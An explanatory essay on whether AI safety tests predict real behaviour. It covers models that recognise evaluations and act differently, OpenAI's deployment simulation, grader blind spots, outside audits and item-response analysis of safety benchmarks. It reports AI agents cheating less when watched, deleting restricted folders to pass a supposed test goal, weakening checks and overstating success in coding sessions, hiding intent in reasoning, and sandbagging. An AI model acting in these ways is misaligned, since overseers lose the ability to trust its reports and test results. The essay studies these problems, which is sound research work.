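Another advantage of real conversations is that they don't look like tests. The researchers asked GPT-5.2 to classify whole conversations as tests or real use. It labelled 5.4% of real conversations as tests, 5.1% of simulated ones and at least 98.9% of the conversations from each traditional test they tried. Exam-style questions and requests for a file called "solution.py" made many of the tests recognisable. *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026) reports the same ability in Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek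 V4 Pro.

A model that can recognise a test when asked may not think about being tested while it works, but GPT-5.2 sometimes did. It reasoned explicitly that it was being evaluated in 1.2% of samples in one group of alignment tests and 26.8% in another, compared with 0.018% of real conversations.

*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) studies AI agents on long tasks in which something relevant to safety comes up, such as a warning, a restriction or an obstacle. For each of six models, it compares the success rate in tests with the success rate in real decisions that required the agent to draw a comparable distinction. All six did worse in the tests, whereas the usual fear is that models behave well in tests and badly elsewhere.

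In an invented example of such a match, an agent in a test is cleaning up a company's files and finds a note saying that one folder needs a manager's approval. The matching case from real use could be an agent that is updating a website and finds that a page is locked pending review. In both cases, the agent has to distinguish an obstacle it may work around from a limit it must respect.

Hsu and Arnesen attribute the gap to models misjudging what a test is for. It was largest in the models that most often stated a wrong objective in their reasoning. In the example, an agent might decide that the evaluators want to see whether it can finish the job despite obstacles, and so delete the folder. An agent doing real work has less reason to guess at a hidden purpose.

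They tested this explanation with an experiment. Telling the agents that they were being evaluated made no significant difference. Telling them the correct objective substantially raised their success rates, and telling them an incorrect one substantially lowered those rates.

The experiment shows that an agent's beliefs about a test's purpose can change its score, but it is weaker evidence that those beliefs caused the original gap. Telling an agent that a test checks whether it respects restrictions is close to telling it to respect them, so a higher score is unsurprising. The pattern across models is also weak evidence because there were only six. Harder test cases could also explain the gap, since evaluators often build tests around difficult situations, while many real warnings are easy to follow. They would explain less of it if the matched decisions were similar in difficulty as well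 as in kind.

The finding about simply mentioning a test also doesn't hold for every model. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added one line to a task that tempts models to cheat, telling them the task was part of a benchmark measuring "agent behaviour". Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's barely changed, from 57% to 53%. peralice did this work in a couple of days and calls it tentative. The added line also hints at the objective, so it is not quite the same as saying "this is a test". Still, evaluators have long worried about models that cheat less when they know someone is measuring their behaviour.

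*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) cites Anthropic's report that awareness of being tested appeared to shape a choice in 43% of its audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. But Anthropic gave little or no estimate of whether that awareness made the model's behaviour better or worse, or by how much, so readers can't tell whether to raise or lower their confidence in the audit.

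### Why a test that is too harsh still misleads

A test that makes models look worse than they are may seem safely cautious. If the gap were the same for every model, it would do little harm, because evaluators could subtract it and the ranking would be correct. Hsu and Arnesen found that it varied. Suppose two agents have these success rates:

| Agent | In the test | In real use |
|---|---|---|
| A | 85% | 90% |
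| B | 70% | 95% |

A company that relied on the test would choose A, although A fails twice as often as B in real use.

The gap can also make safety appear to improve when it hasn't. If B's developer trains a new version that is better at predicting what evaluators want, its test score might rise from 70% to 94%, and the developer would report a large improvement in safety even though the model's behaviour in real use had stayed the same. Training on the test's objective would make this more likely, as Goodhart's law predicts.

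False alarms can also lead a developer to delay a useful model, or to add restrictions that stop an agent from doing harmless work, because of a problem that exists mainly in the test. Developers can't rely on a harsh test as a safety margin either, because the next model may recognise the objective correctly and behave better in the test than outside it. OpenAI has started to track the gap between behaviour in tests and in real use directly, which is better than assuming that tests will always make models look worse.

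### Rare failures and new uses

Comparisons with real use work best for common misbehaviour. OpenAI says that its simulation can't be expected to measure anything rarer than one in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of one million. By the rule of three, a failure rate as high as 3 per million is still plausible after a million replies without a failure. Tests that deliberately provoke dangerous behaviour are therefore still necessary for rare failures, although they reveal little about how often the behaviour will happen.

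The researchers suggest sampling more heavily from the conversations most likely to go wrong, then correcting for this in the calculation. If one conversation in 1,000 mentions explosives and all the dangerous replies come from those conversations, a sample of 100,000 conversations that mention explosives will contain about as many dangerous replies as a random sample of 100 million conversations. The method fails if the dangerous replies come from conversations nobody thought to include.

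Past conversations also reflect what people asked an older model to do. Once a new model can work alone for hours, people will give it longer and riskier tasks. In July 2026, OpenAI reported that it had paused internal use of a model built for long tasks after a series of incidents. It had then turned the failures into new tests, and found that doing better on them led to safer behaviour in real use. This is good evidence that the new tests had some predictive validity, but OpenAI could write them only after the failures had happened.

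Simulating agents is harder than simulating conversations because an agent may take hundreds of actions that depend on files and websites. An unreleased model could do damage if it acted on real ones, so OpenAI has another language model simulate the responses of the agent's tools. When the simulating model had no extra help, a judge model shown a real run and a simulated one mistook the simulated run for the real one only 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, about what guessing would produce, when the simulating model could use the original run, the company's code, past tool responses and read-only connections.

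### Graders on both sides of the comparison

GPT-5 graded both the simulated replies and the real ones, so a forecast can match the observed rate even if both are wrong. Suppose a model produces hateful replies 8 times in 10,000, and the grader misses half of them in both samples. The forecast and the observed rate will both be 4 in 10,000, so the forecast will look accurate even though the true rate is twice as high.

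False alarms can also outnumber real cases when misbehaviour is this rare, so a new model might seem worse only because its style triggers more false alarms. OpenAI had validated its graders for earlier safety reports, but an independent check would need people to read a sample of flagged and unflagged replies written after the release.

Some misbehaviour is visible only in a model's reasoning. A grader can catch a model that plans a lie in its written reasoning, but it may miss one that reasons less legibly or hides its intent. The measured rates of misbehaviour in tests and in real use would then both fall, and comparing them would not reveal what the grader had missed.

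The choice of conversations creates a similar blind spot. The study left out business customers, employees, software that connects directly to OpenAI's models, conversations with attachments, temporary chats and people who don't let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. Someone who plans to misuse a model has an obvious reason to choose a temporary chat. Because the observed rates leave out the same uses, a good match between forecast and observation can't show how the model behaves in them.

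### Letting outsiders check

OpenAI chose the categories, wrote the graders' instructions, ran the simulation and judged the results. Registering predictions in advance limits OpenAI's freedom to pick flattering results, but outsiders can't repeat the study because the conversations are private. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) considers whether public conversations could be used instead.

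Williams and colleagues also ran the simulation on 100,000 conversations from WildChat, the collection that the review of safety benchmarks used for its prevalence figures. The average error was a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for OpenAI's recent data. The WildChat simulation correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave less 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. That is accurate enough for a rough check of a company's claims, but not to settle a close comparison. WildChat may work less well for other companies, because its users were talking to OpenAI models.

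Outsiders can also measure real use directly. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) examined 8,600 sessions in which people used AI agents to write software. In a public collection, 1.9% of sessions contained a severe case of an agent weakening checks on its work without permission, and 1.8% a severe case of an agent overstating its success. In sessions from Transluce, the nonprofit research lab where Zhang works, the rates were 0.0% and 0.1%. The users, tasks and models differed, so neither pair of figures is a general rate for coding agents. A language model again labeled the sessions, though Zhang's team refined the model's instructions by reading individual sessions, particularly to avoid false alarms about severe cases.

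OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (3 December 2026) divides the company's wider approach into fixed tests for known risks, monitoring during training and use, and adversarial audits, in which investigators try to provoke bad behaviour. Deployment simulation falls under monitoring. The combination is sensible, since fixed tests are easy to repeat, monitoring covers real tasks and audits can look for rare failures. But the three methods are not independent checks if they share the same graders, or if OpenAI alone decides which results to publish.

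An outside evaluator can help with this only if the company lets it report its findings. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before release, it worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its public summary. METR also found that its measurement of the model's abilities depended heavily on how it treated the model's frequent cheating, so outside evaluators face the same kinds of choices as the company.

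Transluce has since negotiated a closer look at OpenAI's tests. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, which Transluce published on 13 November 2026, describes a six-week project due to start in early December. Transluce staff will work at OpenAI's offices and assess how well the company's internal tests capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking, which means getting a high score without doing the intended task. They will have access to several models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, and to the models' reasoning, selected tests, many past transcripts and safety documents.

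Transluce accepts no payment for the project and has editorial control over its report. OpenAI approves the staff who take part, decides on requests for more access and can ask for redactions of non-public information. Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, so the public may learn least about the newest systems. The safety and security committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the unredacted findings, and Transluce can also take disputes to it.

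The promised material includes transcripts from training and test runs, but the announcement doesn't mention users' conversations. Transluce may therefore be able to judge whether the tests are well designed but not whether they predict behaviour in real use. To check their predictions, it would need to label a sample of real conversations with its own grader, or at least watch OpenAI do so. Transluce has said it will publish which requests for access OpenAI approved or declined and how those decisions affected its conclusions. The two organisations plan to follow the pilot with a fuller assessment in early 2027.

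## Whether eight safety benchmarks measure different things

Comparing a test with real use requires records that usually only the developer has. An easier check requires only the scores of many models on many benchmarks. Two tests of how readily models refuse harmful requests should rank the models in much the same order (convergent validity), and a test of a different construct should rank them differently (discriminant validity).

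In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) ran this check on eight safety benchmarks, using 5,255 questions and 192 language models. Two of the four researchers work at the UK AI Security Institute. Five of the benchmarks test whether a model refuses harmful requests. The other three cover refusals of harmless requests, harm that depends on context, and truthfulness.

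### Item response theory

A pass rate counts every question equally, although some questions reveal much more about a model than others. Item response theory, which psychologists developed for human exams, gives each model a hidden trait level and each question two properties:

P(safe answer) = 1/(1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

- θ is the model's trait level, such as how readily it refuses harmful requests. The average model is at about 0, and most are between −2 and 2.
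- b is the question's difficulty, the trait level at which a model has a 50% chance of answering safely.
- a is the question's discrimination, which is how sharply that chance rises as θ passes b.

Nobody can observe these quantities directly, so software looks for the values that best fit all the recorded answers. With invented questions, the formula gives these chances of a safe answer:

| Question | a | b | Model with θ = −1 | Model with θ = 1 |
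|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharp | 2 | 0 | 12% | 88% |
| Blunt | 0.2 | 0 | 45% | 55% |
| Sharp but too hard | 2 | 4 | Under 0.01% | 0.2% |

One answer to the sharp question is good evidence of which model an evaluator is testing. An answer to the blunt question provides almost no evidence, because both models pass it about half the time. The third question is also uninformative, because both models nearly always fail it.

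The usual measure of a question's value is its information, a²P(1 − P), where P is the chance of a safe answer. For a model with θ = 0, the sharp question has an information of 4 × 0.25 = 1 and the blunt one 0.04 × 0.25 = 0.01, so an evaluator would need 100 blunt questions to learn as much about that model as from one sharp question.

Exam designers usually have thousands of test-takers, but Fonseca Rivera and colleagues had fewer than 200 models, so some questions seemed good at telling models apart only by luck. When they fitted the formula to one half of the models and then to the other, the 25 AdvBench questions with the highest discrimination in the first half kept only 28% of it in the second. Adding assumptions that pull extreme values towards the average raised this to 68%.

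### Two or three factors

The researchers estimated each model's θ separately on each benchmark, which gave eight numbers per model. They then used factor analysis, which looks for a smaller set of underlying quantities that could explain the correlations among those numbers. For this step they used the 134 models with a valid grade on every question. One factor explained 47% of the variance in the models' trait levels, two explained 69%, and three explained 77%. The three factors were:

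| Factor | Benchmarks | What grades the answers |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal strictness | HarmBench, SORRY-Bench, AHB, and OR-Bench-Hard in reverse | Large language models |
| Truthfulness | TruthfulQA, Do-Not-Answer | A text-similarity model and a classifier |
| Contextual harm | AdvBench, Health-ORSC | Software that matches set phrases |

HarmBench and SORRY-Bench are largely redundant for ranking models. Their trait levels have a correlation of 0.89, where 1 is perfect agreement, 0 is no relationship and −1 is perfect opposition. Both have correlations of about −0.7 with OR-Bench-Hard, on which models score well by answering harmless requests that look harmful. Models that refuse harmful requests more often therefore tend to refuse these harmless ones more often too.

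Averaging the scores on these three benchmarks would be misleading. A chatbot that refused every request would score 100% on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench and 0% on OR-Bench-Hard, for an average of 67%. A chatbot that handled 65% of requests correctly on each benchmark would average 65%, so the one that refused everything would look safer.

The count of three factors is less certain. Some standard criteria favoured two factors and others three, and Fonseca Rivera and colleagues consider only "at least two" to be robust. The number also depends on which tests the researchers include. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026) reports a single dominant factor in MultiJail, a multilingual test of harmful requests.

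The names of the factors are interpretations, and two of them fit only half of their benchmarks. Do-Not-Answer and AdvBench both test refusals of harmful requests, but the first is grouped under truthfulness and the second under contextual harm. The last column of the table suggests that the factors partly reflect the type of grader instead. AdvBench and Health-ORSC are the only two benchmarks whose graders match set phrases. If these graders wrongly count polite warnings as refusals, models that often give warnings will score well on both.

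*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) gives independent evidence that this can happen. The study ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and found that safety benchmarks for the same concept often ranked models quite differently. Agreement between two benchmarks was better predicted by whether both used a language model as the grader than by whether both tested the same concept. Researchers could check the three factors by regrading the AdvBench and Health-ORSC answers with a language model. If those two benchmarks then joined the refusal group, the third factor would be an artefact of the grading.

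Estimating one θ per benchmark also assumes that each benchmark measures one trait. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (Stewart, Botter and colleagues, 2026) tested this for HarmBench with results from 81 models. Models' trait levels on direct harmful requests correlated at 0.79 with those on requests with added context, but trait levels on requests for copyrighted text correlated at only 0.45 and 0.60 with the other two. A likely reason is that a model can reproduce a song's lyrics only if it has memorised them. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues used 296 of HarmBench's 400 questions, so they probably left out the 100 or so on copyright. Stewart and colleagues found that even without those questions, two traits predicted models' answers slightly better than one.

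### Replacing a benchmark with ten questions

An adaptive test uses the information formula to choose each question. It starts with an estimate of the model's θ, gives the model the most informative question at that level, updates the estimate and repeats. Two models may therefore get different questions, but their estimates are on the same scale.

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues chose the questions using three-quarters of the models and tested the method on the rest. On HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and OR-Bench-Hard, about ten questions were enough to rank the models in nearly the same order as the full benchmark, with correlations of 0.92 to 0.94. That reduces the testing needed for each model by 97% to 99%. In *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*, Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026) studied six benchmarks and reported reductions of at least 80%, and up to 99.9%, wherever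 a short test could closely reproduce the full ranking. The two teams had only HarmBench in common, so their results are mostly separate evidence that the method works.

 HarmBench is the only benchmark that both teams used, so the two results are mostly separate evidence that the method works.

Most of the saving comes from asking fewer questions, however they are selected. Choosing ten questions deliberately, rather than at random, reduced the error in the estimated score by 18% to 34%. With 50 questions, random selection did as well as deliberate selection or better on five of the eight benchmarks.

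The method may also work less well on new models, the ones evaluators most want to test. *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression* (2026) describes an experiment on capability benchmarks in which researchers chose questions using weaker models and then tested stronger ones. Nearly all the methods for choosing questions did worse than random selection. A company that relied on a ten-question test would need to run the full benchmark on new models occasionally.

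A more serious problem for safety is that a question can reveal a danger without helping to rank models, as when every model gives working instructions for a poison. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues removed questions on which all models got the same result, as is normal in this kind of analysis. But an evaluator who wants to know whether any model is safe enough should keep the questions that every model fails.

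### Detecting models that change their behaviour in tests

Item response theory also predicts which questions a model should pass. Suppose a model has a 95% chance of passing an easy question and a 5% chance of passing a hard one. It has a 90% chance of passing the easy one and failing the hard one, but only a 0.25% chance of doing the reverse. Both patterns score one out of two, but the second is suspicious.

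The researchers used this idea to look for sandbagging, which usually means deliberately underperforming on a test. In their version, models looked stricter than usual instead of less able, because the researchers told them they were being evaluated and should be as cautious as possible. Some models acted stricter on every question, some only in their weakest category of harm, and some only when a trigger phrase appeared.

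With a cut-off that wrongly flagged 10% of normal models, the check caught 90% of the runs in which models changed only their weakest category and 97% of those with a trigger phrase. It caught 35% of the runs in which models were cautious throughout, because a model that is always cautious looks like an ordinary model with a higher θ. Comparing each model's θ with an earlier estimate caught 84% of those runs, but the earlier estimate has to come from when the model was behaving normally.

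These were easy cases, since the models were following a simple instruction and not trying to avoid detection. If sandbagging were rare, most flags would also be false alarms. The check could help evaluators decide which models to investigate, but a flag by itself would be weak evidence of deception.

### Whether safety scores track capability

An older worry is that safety benchmarks mostly measure how capable a model is. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) combined the results of 12 capability benchmarks into one score for each of 26 chat models, then compared it with the models' safety scores. About half of the safety benchmarks closely tracked capability. The correlation was 0.82 for ETHICS, a test of moral knowledge, and 0.81 for a multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA. For three tests of jailbreaks, the correlation was between −0.28 and −0.43, so more capable models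 tended to do somewhat worse. Ren and colleagues warned that companies could engage in "safetywashing", their term for presenting ordinary gains in capability as progress on safety.

The 2026 study included no capability benchmarks, so it can't confirm or refute the claim that safety benchmarks largely measure capability. If all eight had mainly measured capability, a single factor should have explained the results well, and it didn't. But the truthfulness factor could still partly reflect capability.

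Ai2, a US research institute, ran a more direct test in *BenchMIRT* (2026). It analysed 100 models' results on ten safety benchmarks and six reasoning benchmarks, using software that wasn't given these labels. The analysis found two main dimensions, which Ai2 interpreted as safety and general reasoning. Six tests of jailbreaks and harmful requests followed the safety dimension much more closely than the reasoning one. BBQ, a test of social bias, had a correlation of 0.85 with reasoning.

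Desai and colleagues also found that accuracy on BBQ correlated more closely with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks. In one BBQ question, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model has to say who is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell. A model might answer "John" because of a stereotype or because it reasons badly, and its score is the same either way. This matters because BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result that companies publish with a new model.

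Ren and colleagues' main finding therefore holds up fairly well if it isn't applied to all safety benchmarks. Correlations also depend on the choice of metric. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) studied R-Judge, a benchmark in which models label records of AI agents' actions as safe or unsafe. Its main score had a correlation of 0.76 with a test of general knowledge, but the share of harmless records labelled correctly had a correlation of only 0.16 with that test. Small samples can also mislead. Wang and colleagues found that the correlation between two agent-safety metrics was −0.64 with seven models and 0.02 with 18.

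A safety metric can track capability and still be valid. A medical chatbot that knows more about drug interactions will probably give less dangerous advice, so it should score higher on a good test of its advice. It would be a mistake to credit that improvement to safety training, or to assume that the gain in capability also made the chatbot harder to misuse.

### Agreement between tests and harm in real use

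Benchmarks can agree because they miss the same problem. Suppose two benchmarks use blunt, single-message requests for help with crimes, and a developer trains its model to refuse them. The model's score might rise from 80% to 95% on both. But if criminals usually spread their requests over several innocent-looking messages, the model might help them as often as before. Adding a third benchmark of the same kind would make the result look more secure, but it would also leave out these multi-message requests.

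Disagreement is also hard to interpret. Two bias benchmarks may rank models differently because one is faulty, or because they measure different kinds of bias. A model can be fair in hiring decisions and still repeat stereotypes in stories. Desai and colleagues therefore don't treat low agreement between safety benchmarks as proof that any of them is faulty.

More models and better statistics can't show whether harm falls when a score rises, because every number in these analyses comes from a test. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues acknowledge that a short test can reproduce a benchmark's result without showing that the benchmark predicts safety in use. Finding out whether it does requires data from outside the tests, such as the real replies that OpenAI compared with its forecasts, and preferably records of what people did with those replies.
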